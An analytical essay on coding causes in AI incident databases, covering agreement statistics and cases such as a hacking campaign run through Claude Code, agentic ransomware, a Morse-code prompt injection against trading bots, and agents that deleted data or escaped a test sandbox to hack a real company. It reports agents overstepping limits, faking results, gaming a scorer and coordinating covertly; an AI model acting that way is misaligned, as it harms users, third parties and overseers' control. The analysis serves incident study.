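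Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table applies the formula to an invented result in which two raters agree on 24 of 30 causal codes. Cohen's kappa normally calculates chance agreement from the two raters' own codes, but this example uses the frequencies on the AIID's page.

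| Axis | Most common value | Agreement expected by chance | Invented result | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Post-deployment, 97% | 94% | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Entity | AI, 71% | 58% | 7 of 10 | 0.28 |
| Intent | Unintentional, 57% | 50% | 7 of 10 | 0.40 |
| All three | | 67% | 24 of 30 | 0.39 |

An exact match of 80% corresponds here to only "fair" agreement on who caused the harm and whether it was intended. Kappa, however, becomes very unstable when nearly every case has the same value. If the raters had agreed on nine timing codes instead of ten, the kappa for timing would have fallen from 1.00 to about −0.7. The pilot's incidents were also spread evenly across domains, so the true rates of chance agreement in that sample may have been somewhat different.

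These effects inflate the scores of people and models alike, so they don't by themselves explain why the models beat the human baseline. Beating the baseline comfortably also doesn't show that the task is easy. The reviewers must have disagreed on some of the 30 ratings for every model to exceed the baseline, and since timing is so uniform, they probably disagreed mostly about entity and intent. The researchers say the EU risk levels looked hard partly because the human baseline there was relatively high. By the same reasoning, causal coding could look easy because its human baseline was low.

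The comparison also favours the models. The researchers compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the consensus, which is likely to contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's first attempt. Suppose each reviewer and a model are independently right 90% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and discussion always resolves disagreements correctly. The reviewers will initially agree 82% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong. The model will match the consensus about 89% of the time, so it would appear to beat the human baseline by seven percentage points despite being only as accurate as each reviewer.

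The sample is too small to establish much about how often raters agree. If two raters agree on seven of ten entity codes, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The 30 causal ratings are less informative than 30 independent ratings would be, because they come from only ten incidents and a confusing story is likely to affect both the entity and intent codes.

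### Delegated operations and ambiguous cases

The pilot study provides little information about the incidents that are hardest to code. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its ten incidents by domain and does not name them, so a reader cannot check whether any was a delegated operation. If delegated operations made up 2% of the database, a random sample of ten would have about an 82% chance of including none. The share is probably higher among recent incidents, given the agent cases in Atherton's summer roundup. Even if the sample included one delegated operation, that case contributed only one entity code and one intent code.

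Two raters can also agree on an ambiguous case without resolving the ambiguity. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorted AI incidents into six classes of failure. An engineer at Meta then classified 20 of them without seeing the author's labels. The two sets of labels matched on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00. Chance alone would have produced about 21% agreement.

The engineer had nevertheless marked four of the 20 as structurally ambiguous. Two involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented, which could be classified by mechanism, as hallucination, or by consequence, as legal liability. Both raters chose the consequence. The author takes the perfect agreement as strong evidence that the categories are clear enough for experts to use consistently. It shows that these two people resolved the ambiguous cases the same way, but another pair might have consistently chosen the mechanism,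 which would have changed the totals.

The same could happen with the entity axis. Two reviewers and eight models might all code the pension fraud as "Human" because frauds usually have a human culprit. They would agree perfectly, but the code would still omit the agent's part in the crime. Agreement measures whether raters apply a definition in the same way, so it cannot show that asking for a "main cause" was sensible.

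### Plans for a larger study

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot used two reviewers and ten incidents, which the researchers acknowledge is a limited benchmark. On taxonomies with one rating per incident, a single changed answer moves the exact-match rate by ten percentage points, so they treat differences of one or two incidents as noise. They recommend using more reviewers and more incidents.

Their charts page now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article on this will follow. The tracker's home page still says that nobody has completed a systematic validation. The pilot could justify the first claim without counting as a systematic validation.

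*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) sets a higher standard. It tested a language model on a random sample of 100 incidents, asking which workplace tasks each one involved. The model's kappa against the researchers' consensus was 0.76, which is usually considered substantial agreement but fell short of the reference level the researchers had set.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used kappa to measure agreement between every pair of human raters and between each human and the model. The model was therefore compared with individual raters, as the humans were, rather than with a consensus. The paper tested one model in one run on two questions, and recommends at least a second model, a second run and five human raters with complete ratings per topic. Its instructions allow the model to answer "indeterminate"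 and tell it to choose that answer over "false" when in doubt.

The most useful improvement to the MIT codes would be to report agreement on entity and intent separately, corrected for chance, and to include enough delegated operations to see how raters handle them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has announced a more general plan. It intends to have experts review a larger sample, refine the prompts further, and set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks, because it developed the current prompt changes on the same ten incidents it used to test them. It will then run the whole collection through the updated model and prompts, so the recorded causes of old incidents may change even without new evidence.

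## Harm that a person orders and an agent carries out

Several incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) involve people who directed an AI agent to carry out a crime, and some of these have published causal codes. The most heavily reported is a hacking campaign that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The AIID record, *Incident 1263*, has 34 reports and is dated 13 November 2025, when Anthropic published its findings.

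### Who did what in the GTG-1002 campaign

Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers used Claude Code, a programming agent, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to copies of Claude and tracked the results. They also bypassed Claude's safeguards, partly by hiding the purpose of the work.

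The report divides the campaign into six phases, in which the people and the agent had quite different jobs.

| Phase | What the people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Picked each target and started the framework | Very little |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Reviewed the findings | Mapped the targets' systems and looked for weak points, on several targets at once |
| 3. Finding a way in | Approved the move from testing to a real break-in | Found vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested code to exploit them |
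| 4. Moving through the network | Reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened |
| 5. Taking data | Approved what to take | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value |
| 6. Records and handover | Apparently passed their access on to other teams | Documented the whole attack |

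In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The full report gives times for two examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing.

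The people delegated this operation, but they kept more control over it than the fraudster did in the invented pension case. They chose which organisations to attack and could stop the operation at each escalation. Claude made many smaller choices, such as which accounts inside a network were worth having and which stolen data would interest a spy.

### The 80 to 90% figure

Anthropic's best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of it, but sources differ on what the percentage measures. In the full report, it is a share of "tactical" work, with people supplying 10 to 20% of the total effort. In the shorter post, it is a share of the campaign, and in the AIID's description it is a share of "multi-stage intrusions". Only the full report's wording excludes strategic decisions such as picking targets, and people made those decisions.

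Anthropic bases the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but gives no formula. The operators' share of the two worked examples is between 1% and 14% when measured by time spent, but would be close to 100% when measured by the number of decisions to escalate. Neither measure includes the work of building the framework.

The hacking campaign that used Claude still required substantial human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system, and that people did it. He added that after Claude listed a target's assets, a person reviewed the list before Claude started testing them. Klein called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but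 not "fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. In SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, he instead emphasized that the operators mostly gave simple oversight commands.

Klein also mentioned, as evidence that the hackers were Chinese, that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. These hours also suggest that progress depended on people being at work, because an agent that needed very little supervision could have carried on overnight.

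Outside researchers had little evidence to check these claims against. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an attack. He also thought the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partner organisations. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often people had to intervene or which tasks the AI had sped up.

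Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motives, telling a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made its accusations without evidence, as Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reported. Anthropic's own report gives a more specific reason for caution about autonomy. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, so the operators had to check its claims.

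The AIID's 34 reports do not settle the matter, because nearly all are news coverage of Anthropic's announcement. One, from The Cyber Express, states that the AI made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected that figure a day after publication to thousands of requests, often several per second, but the AIID's evidence still includes the error. The AIID's description also states that the AI extracted data "across roughly 30 targets", but only a handful of the intrusions are known to have succeeded.

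Anthropic puts the AI's share of the work at 80 to 90%, and a sceptic might put it at 40%. The codes would probably be the same either way, because none of them depends on that share.

### The codes for Incident 1263

As of August 2026, the record had five machine-assigned codes. For each code, the table gives the words in the AIID's copy of the definitions that best support it and the main difficulty with it.

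| Field | Published code | Supporting words | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | "improper use of AI systems" | The AI level covers "decisions or actions made by the AI system itself" |
| Intent | Intentional | "expected outcomes from pursuing a specific goal" | The definition does not specify whose goal |
| Timing | Post-deployment | "the misuse of AI for harmful purposes" | None |
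| Domain | Malicious Actors & Misuse | The name of the domain | None |
| Subdomain | 4.1, Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | "malicious surveillance" | The aim must be to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour |

Coders go by what the sources present as the main cause, so the Human code follows fairly naturally. Roughly 16 of the 34 headlines on the record describe hackers, spies or other attackers using, hijacking or directing the AI, while nine describe attacks that AI runs, drives, orchestrates or carries out. A model given mostly headlines of the second kind might have coded the incident as AI. Anthropic's report would support either code, sometimes in a single sentence, as when it describes how "the AI autonomously discovered vulnerabilities in targets selected by human operators".

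The model's subdomain label, 4.1, is much harder to defend. Subdomain 4.2 has "Cyberattacks" in its name, and the campaign consisted of cyberattacks. Subdomain 4.1 covers disinformation, surveillance, censorship and propaganda that aim to manipulate "political processes, public opinion, and behavior". The model may have assigned 4.1 because spying is loosely a form of surveillance, but Anthropic describes the theft of proprietary data and credentials, with no attempt to sway anyone.

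The choice of 4.2 is somewhat debatable because the category's description is narrower than its name. It covers using AI to develop cyber weapons or to cause mass harm with weapons, and GTG-1002 relied largely on ordinary security-testing tools. But Claude also wrote code to exploit the vulnerabilities it found, which is at least close to developing a cyber weapon. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers may have wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington about what China could do. That motive would bring the case nearer to 4.1, but it is speculative and seems unlikely to have determined the classification.

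Mylius's tool stores a justification that might explain the choice, but the AIID's page for the incident shows only the codes. Anyone who filters for 4.2 to find cyberattacks will miss the best-known AI-run hacking campaign in the database.

### What the codes leave out

Suppose that a member of the same group had broken into the same networks by typing every command himself, and had used Claude only to write one essential script. The AI system would still be implicated, so the case could enter the AIID. It would be classified as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment, under malicious actors. The MIT taxonomy as the AIID applies it has only the five fields in the table above, and none of them would distinguish this case from an operation in which an agent did most of the technical work.

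Other parts of the record do preserve the difference. The title refers to "Autonomous Cyber Espionage", and the description repeats the 80 to 90% figure and says the AI worked "independently". The implicated systems include Claude Code, "AI agent systems" and "GTG-1002's autonomous orchestration framework". One name in the deployer field, "State-linked operator using autonomous AI-enabled intrusion workflows", covers both the principal and the agent.

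A researcher can search these names, but the names are only a rough guide to autonomy. In April 2026, the AI Incident Database's page for *Agentic AI system*, an earlier label of this kind, grouped the GTG-1002 campaign with cases such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The label shows that an agent was involved, but not how much the agent did or whether anyone wanted the result. Combining it with the Human and Intentional codes would narrow the search to something like delegated crime, if editors had applied the label consistently.

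The entry for this campaign in ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques that the hackers used. The adversary is the grammatical subject of all 26 explanations, usually in the form "the adversary used Claude Code to" do something. The entry lists Claude as a resource that the hackers obtained, under a heading for artificial intelligence, and lists the security-testing tools the same way under another heading.

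ATT&CK exists to describe adversaries, so this convention makes sense, but it can leave the agent out completely. Anthropic's report describes Claude systematically trying stolen credentials on internal systems. MITRE's entry for the use of valid accounts describes the adversary trying the credentials on the same list of systems and doesn't mention Claude. Elsewhere, the entry notes that some data collection happened "without human direction", but again only in free text.

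The OECD's monitor comes closer to describing both the misuse and the autonomy. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) includes an AI-generated explanation that describes hackers misusing Claude "to carry out cyber operations autonomously". The structured fields below it cover industries, affected parties and types of harm, among other things, but not autonomy. They list the AI system's task as "Content generation", which doesn't fit breaking into computer networks well.

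The monitor also generates a separate explanation for each news article, and these vary with the coverage. According to the explanation for the BBC's article, the attacks "were not fully autonomous". The explanation for a Daily Wire article says the attack involved minimal human intervention. The one for a South Korean newspaper's article says the AI's "misuse and malfunction" both played a direct role, because Claude had hallucinated some of its results. A pipeline that pools all the reports and returns one code conceals such differences between accounts of the AI's part in the same campaign.

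### Three criminal schemes under one set of codes

Before the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude was involved in another group of crimes, which Anthropic described in a threat report in August 2025. The AI Incident Database covers that report as *Incident 1201*. Incident 1201 has the same codes as Incident 1263 (Human, Intentional, Post-deployment, and Malicious Actors & Misuse) but a different subdomain, 4.2, for cyberattacks.

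The record combines three unrelated schemes. As Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) summarises them, one was a large extortion operation using Claude Code, another was a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and in the last a criminal with only basic coding skills sold ransomware that AI had generated. The AI had a different role in each:

- In the extortion operation, which hit at least 17 organisations, the hacker used Claude to break into networks, help decide which data to take and write the demands, according to Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025). This is at least partly a delegated operation.
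- The North Korean operatives used Claude to create convincing profiles for themselves as technology workers. People then took the jobs, so the AI mostly helped them to pass as someone else.
- The ransomware seller used AI to make a product. The harm came later, when his customers used it.

The codes Human and Intentional fit all three schemes, but only if one ignores these differences. The subdomain fits them less well. Ransomware is malware, so 4.2 is a natural choice for the third scheme. The employment scheme is a fraud and the extortion has elements of blackmail, so both belong under 4.3. If an editor had given each scheme its own incident ID, the subdomain codes might well have differed. The full report from Anthropic (2025) also includes case studies of a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and a service for synthetic identities, none of which appears in the record's description.

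In its later report on GTG-1002, Anthropic writes that people were still "very much in the loop" in the summer's hacking. It calls the autumn's hacking a clear escalation because people intervened much less often, despite the larger scale. On Anthropic's account, then, the main development between Incident 1201 and Incident 1263 was an increase in autonomy. Yet the two incidents have the same causal codes. Only their subdomains differ, and the more autonomous campaign is the one outside the category for cyberattacks.

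Records like these also depend heavily on which cases AI companies publish. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases in it are the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse. Highly autonomous operations are more notable than someone asking for help with a phishing email, so they probably make up a larger share of the cases in company reports than of misuse overall.

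### JADEPUFFER, an operation without a code

Incident 1578 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig reported in July 2026. The attacker got in through an internet-facing copy of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and then reached a production database. According to the AIID, the attack damaged the victim's systems, allegedly beyond recovery, and included a ransom demand.

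As of 19 August 2026, the record had no MIT codes. The incident may have codes in the separate AI Incident Tracker, but readers of the AIID record would not see them.

Coding it would be difficult, partly because the sources disagree about what JADEPUFFER is. Sysdig gave the name to the "operator" behind what it considers the first documented extortion operation driven from start to finish by a large language model. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) uses the name for the ransomware itself, which it says "autonomously executed a destructive extortion campaign" without human intervention. The AIID's editors list JADEPUFFER as a deployer, alongside "Cybercriminals" and "Agentic threat actors", and list "Agentic ransomware" among the implicated systems. A coder would naturally choose Human as the entity if the name refers to a person or gang, but would have to choose AI if it refers to the software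 and the coder follows the source's wording.

The sources also disagree about whether people took part. One of the AIID's four reports on the case, from the trade publication Dark Reading, describes extortion "without a human operator", while ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that the attack "still needed a human in the loop". Both could be true of different stages of the attack. Somebody presumably set up the agent and stood to collect the ransom, even if nobody guided it through the victim's systems.

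The intent code is also uncertain, because the AIID's short description does not establish whether the operator ever meant to restore the data. Extortionists usually need victims to believe that paying will bring their data back, so the operator may not have planned to destroy it permanently. If the agent did that on its own initiative, the demand for money was intentional but the permanent loss may not have been, as with the theft and the frozen pension in the invented fraud. If the operator never meant to restore anything, both were intentional.

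### The case for calling it human

Human is a reasonable choice of main cause, at least for the GTG-1002 campaign. The hackers wanted the secrets, chose the targets and could use whatever Claude found. They also approved the steps from surveying a network to breaking in and stealing data. Claude chose many of the methods, but it had no evident stake or purpose of its own in the espionage.

This argument is stronger because the hackers deceived Claude, presenting the work as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm. Copying the data was an expected result of Claude's steps, but in a real security test the owner has agreed to the intrusion and nothing is stolen. A coder who named AI as the entity would have trouble classifying intent. "Intentional" would attribute to Claude an aim that the hackers had hidden from it, while "Unintentional" would put an organised spying campaign in the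 same group as robotaxi collisions.

Slattery and colleagues treat autonomous weapons as mostly human misuse, which also supports the Human code for the GTG-1002 campaign. Those weapons can select their own targets, whereas people selected the campaign's targets, so the case for a human cause is stronger for the campaign.

However, these arguments concern who was responsible for the campaign, and they would hold equally well whether Claude had done 20% or 99% of the work. If the group had hired ten junior hackers, matching Klein's estimate of ten people, the Human code would have covered both those who ordered the break-ins and those who carried them out. Because Claude did most of that work instead, the code covers only the people who gave the orders.

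After discovering the attacks, Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts and notified the authorities, which are standard responses to human misuse. To help prevent further attacks, it also improved its detection of cyber misuse and began to prototype early-warning systems for autonomous attacks. Those systems depend on knowing how an agent behaves when it works at this speed and scale.

The argument for a human cause also weakens as people hand over more decisions. GTG-1002's operators chose the organisations and approved the break-ins, whereas the fraudster in the pension example let the agent choose even the victim. JADEPUFFER's place between these two depends on facts missing from the AIID's description, including who picked the database and whether anyone approved its destruction.

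## Harm by agents that nobody ordered

The people behind the GTG-1002 campaign wanted to break into those networks, regardless of how much of the work Claude did. The AI Incident Database (AIID) also includes incidents in which an agent did something its principal had not asked for or had expressly forbidden. These are especially hard to classify on the intent axis, because an outcome is intentional if it was expected "from pursuing a goal", and a principal and an agent can be pursuing different goals.

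The principal's goal is what the person or group behind the agent wants done. The agent's working goal is what its steps are directed at while it acts. Outsiders have to infer the working goal from those steps and from any reasoning the system writes down. The two goals are usually so close that nobody needs to distinguish them. But suppose a woman asks an agent to free up space on her laptop, and it deletes her wedding videos because they are the largest files. The loss was an expected result of the agent's plan, but she didn't expect it. Under the MIT definitions, the loss is Intentional if "goal" means the agent's goal and Unintentional if it means hers.

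### Agents that overstep a harmless task

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the entrepreneur community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly made up test results and data, and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the database, which delayed the recovery.

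Lemkin wanted to build software and keep his data, so the deletion was unexpected relative to his goal and is coded Unintentional. The code relative to the agent's goal depends on what the agent's plan predicted the commands would do, which the coverage does not establish. If the plan included emptying the database, perhaps to get past some error, the deletion was an expected outcome and is coded Intentional. If the agent misjudged what the commands would do, the deletion was Unintentional relative to either goal. The AIID's editors point readers to a similar incident that sounds like a misjudgement, in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding tool, reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a series of commands.

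*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Replit's agent as later admitting that it deleted the database "without permission" during the freeze. This apparent confession is weak evidence of what the agent's plan predicted. A language model that has to explain a deletion can look back over the session and describe both the command and the rule it broke, even if its earlier planning included neither the damage nor the rule.

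The published codes are AI, Unintentional and Post-deployment. Choosing AI as the entity is unsurprising, since Replit or its AI is the grammatical subject of all five headlines on the record. A coder could still have chosen Human, on the grounds that people let an experimental agent change live data.

The subdomain is 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably. Subdomain 7.1, which covers AI systems that act in conflict with the goals of their designers or users, would also have fitted an agent that made changes during a freeze. The model seems to choose 7.3 for almost every incident in this domain. On the AI Incident Database's page of MIT codes, 253 of the 261 incidents in domain 7 are in 7.3. Many of those incidents predate today's agents, so the figures do not prove that the model misclassifies agents that act against their users' goals.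 But a model that has classed an incident as a lack of capability will probably also code its intent as Unintentional.

The agent's plan is easier to infer in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had been testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, so she connected it to her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval.

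Yue's real inbox was much larger, and she says the agent lost the approval rule during context compaction. Compaction shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the session fits within the amount of text a model can handle at once. If the shortened version omits a rule, the agent continues without it. Yue's agent began deleting emails. She repeatedly told it to stop but could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini to shut it down.

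Yue wanted a tidier inbox and a veto over each deletion. Deletions without her approval were unexpected relative to that goal, so the code is Unintentional. After the agent lost the approval rule, its goal was presumably just to clear out the inbox. Deleting emails was an expected outcome of that goal, so the code relative to it is Intentional. The loss of the rule explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop.

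The AIID's record showed no MIT codes as of 8 September 2026. Its title says the agent "tried to delete" the emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which is AI-generated, says the agent deleted hundreds of them and calls this a malfunction. Software that follows its remaining instructions does not malfunction in the way a driverless car does when it fails to detect a lorry, but a coder who adopted the word "malfunction" would naturally choose Unintentional.

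The party fields do not reliably identify the principals in such cases. The AIID's editors list Yue as both a deployer and a harmed party. They list Lemkin, who was giving Replit's agent instructions, only as a harmed party, and list Replit and its agent among the deployers. This distinction has some logic, because Yue ran OpenClaw on her own machine while Replit provided its agent as a service. But anyone who searches the deployer field for the people instructing agents will miss Lemkin.

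There have been many similar incidents. In a roundup of February to April 2026, Atherton put seven of 109 new incident IDs under failures of agents and workflow software. One agent reportedly wiped a user's whole D: drive while trying to clear a project cache. Another reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on a task in its staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. Atherton distinguished such cases, which he called "delegated work going wrong", from a group of five in which the concern was abusive or unauthorised use.

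Atherton's distinction is based on the goals of the people involved, and it works well when only the aims of the agent's principal matter. He didn't use it in his next roundup, for May to July, where he grouped the OpenClaw case with a trading bot that a stranger tricked, a set of agents that broke out of a test, and the JADEPUFFER ransomware.

### An outsider who redirects someone else's agent

In the trading-bot incident, someone did want the harm, but that person was not the bot's principal. Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, answers users on the social network X. It was linked to Bankrbot, a bot that could move cryptocurrency out of a wallet associated with Grok. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, an X user reportedly sent a membership token to Grok's wallet in May 2026, then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankrbot. The message was an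 instruction to send 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB to a particular wallet, and Bankrbot reportedly obeyed. The recipient soon sold the tokens, which had been worth about $200,000. According to the record, somebody later returned or converted linked funds.

Giskard's report, one of the two on the record, describes this as prompt injection, in which an attacker puts an instruction into material that an AI system is processing and the system treats it as a command. The Morse code probably helped to disguise the instruction.

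The incident involves at least three goals. The X user presumably wanted the tokens, so the loss was Intentional relative to that goal. The companies running the bots wanted them to serve customers, so the loss was Unintentional relative to theirs. The bots had narrower working goals. Grok's was to translate and relay a message, and Bankrbot's was to carry out a transfer. The movement of the tokens was an expected outcome of Bankrbot's steps, so a coder who goes by the agent's goal could choose AI and Intentional.

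That code would be misleading. Bankrbot would have performed the same steps, harmlessly, if someone with authority over the wallet had asked for the transfer. The transfer was harmful because the person who ordered it had no right to the money, and there is no sign that either bot took this into account.

Human and Intentional are therefore the most natural codes, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) supports them by describing an attacker who exploited both agents. The case would then have the same causal codes as the GTG-1002 campaign, although those hackers used an agent through their own accounts and this user hijacked one that served other people. The subdomain might show this difference. Subdomain 2.2, on security vulnerabilities in AI systems, would draw attention to the hijacking, while 4.3, on fraud and scams, would group the case with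 ordinary fraud. The AIID's page showed no MIT codes as of 25 August 2026.

The deployer field does not show who was in charge either. The editors list both the X user and Bankr, the company behind the bot, as deployers, so a reader could not tell from the names alone which of them ran the bot and which tricked it.

### A test that reached a real company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, as far as anyone has reported. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent had to break into a practice target through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success.

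OpenAI had authorised hacking, but only of the practice targets. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet, with access to an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got around these controls and took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

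*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to use the package service as a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

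Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the practice targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and OpenAI says none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the flags, but what they read about ExploitGym suggested that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could try to fool it, and only secondarily to find answers. OpenAI emphasizes the search for answers more. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

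OpenAI's main goal was to measure its models' skills inside a sealed environment. The breach of Hugging Face was unexpected relative to that goal, so the code is Unintentional. The agents' working goal was to get a passing score on their tasks, and they deliberately broke into Hugging Face as a step toward it. Relative to their goal, the code is Intentional whether they were after the scorer's design or the answers, because the definition covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including the means to it.

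OpenAI's account supports both codes. In the introduction to its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", and soon afterwards says that the agents attacked Hugging Face "in pursuit of their goal" of solving the tasks. A language model that had to pick one code from this text could find wording close to the MIT definition of either.

The written reasoning in the transcripts makes Intentional more plausible than it was for Replit's agent, because at least some agents evidently recognised that they were about to break into a real company's systems without permission. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, because its instructions were to attack the practice target and "not external HF". It paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents refused to join in, and one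 called the attack "clearly unethical".

The exchange also makes it harder to identify an agent's own goal. OpenAI lists agents "adopting goals from one another" among the causes, and says that some stopped reasoning about what would help with their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest of the group. By then, the original instruction was a poor guide to what some agents were doing. A coder would have to decide which goal to count: the one OpenAI set, the one the agent started with, or the one it picked up from the message board.

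These motives are somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agent's reasoning look better than it was. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

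The breach arguably had a human cause as well. OpenAI chose to run the evaluation with reduced safeguards. One of its internal teams had noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, more than a month before the breach. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. A coder who gave most weight to OpenAI's decisions would choose Human and Unintentional, treating the breach as an unintended result of inadequate precautions.

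Timing is also hard to classify here, though it is normally the easy axis. The research model had no end users, so its part in the attack was Pre-deployment. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released to the public, which suggests Post-deployment for its part, or Other for the incident as a whole.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* has 12 reports but no MIT codes. The editors list OpenAI as the developer and deployer, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) attributes the breach to a single agent's "malfunction and unauthorized use". "Unauthorized use" suggests that somebody misused the system, but the only users were OpenAI's testers, who had not directed the attack.

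### Whether an AI system's harm can be intentional

Under the MIT definition, harm that nobody ordered can seemingly count as intentional, since the goal need not be a person's. The description of subdomain 7.1, on AI pursuing its own goals, lists reward hacking as one source of such behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend, and OpenAI identifies it as a main driver of the Hugging Face breach.

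However, the taxonomy's example of an intentional risk is an AI programmed to deceive, and there the goal belongs to the programmer. Wang and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that takes actions toward "user-specified goals". By that definition, an agent that departs from its user's goal has failed at its task, and it would be odd to say it had a separate purpose. They use the term "boundary violation" when an agent acts beyond what its user understood they had delegated. That term would describe both the Replit and the OpenClaw cases without any judgement about intent.

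The strongest reason to judge intent by the principal's goal is that judging it by the agent's goal could make almost everything Intentional. Agents choose steps toward a goal, so most of what they do is an expected outcome of pursuing it. Only their mispredictions would remain Unintentional. An agent that clears out an inbox after losing a rule would get the same code as one that schemes against its developer.

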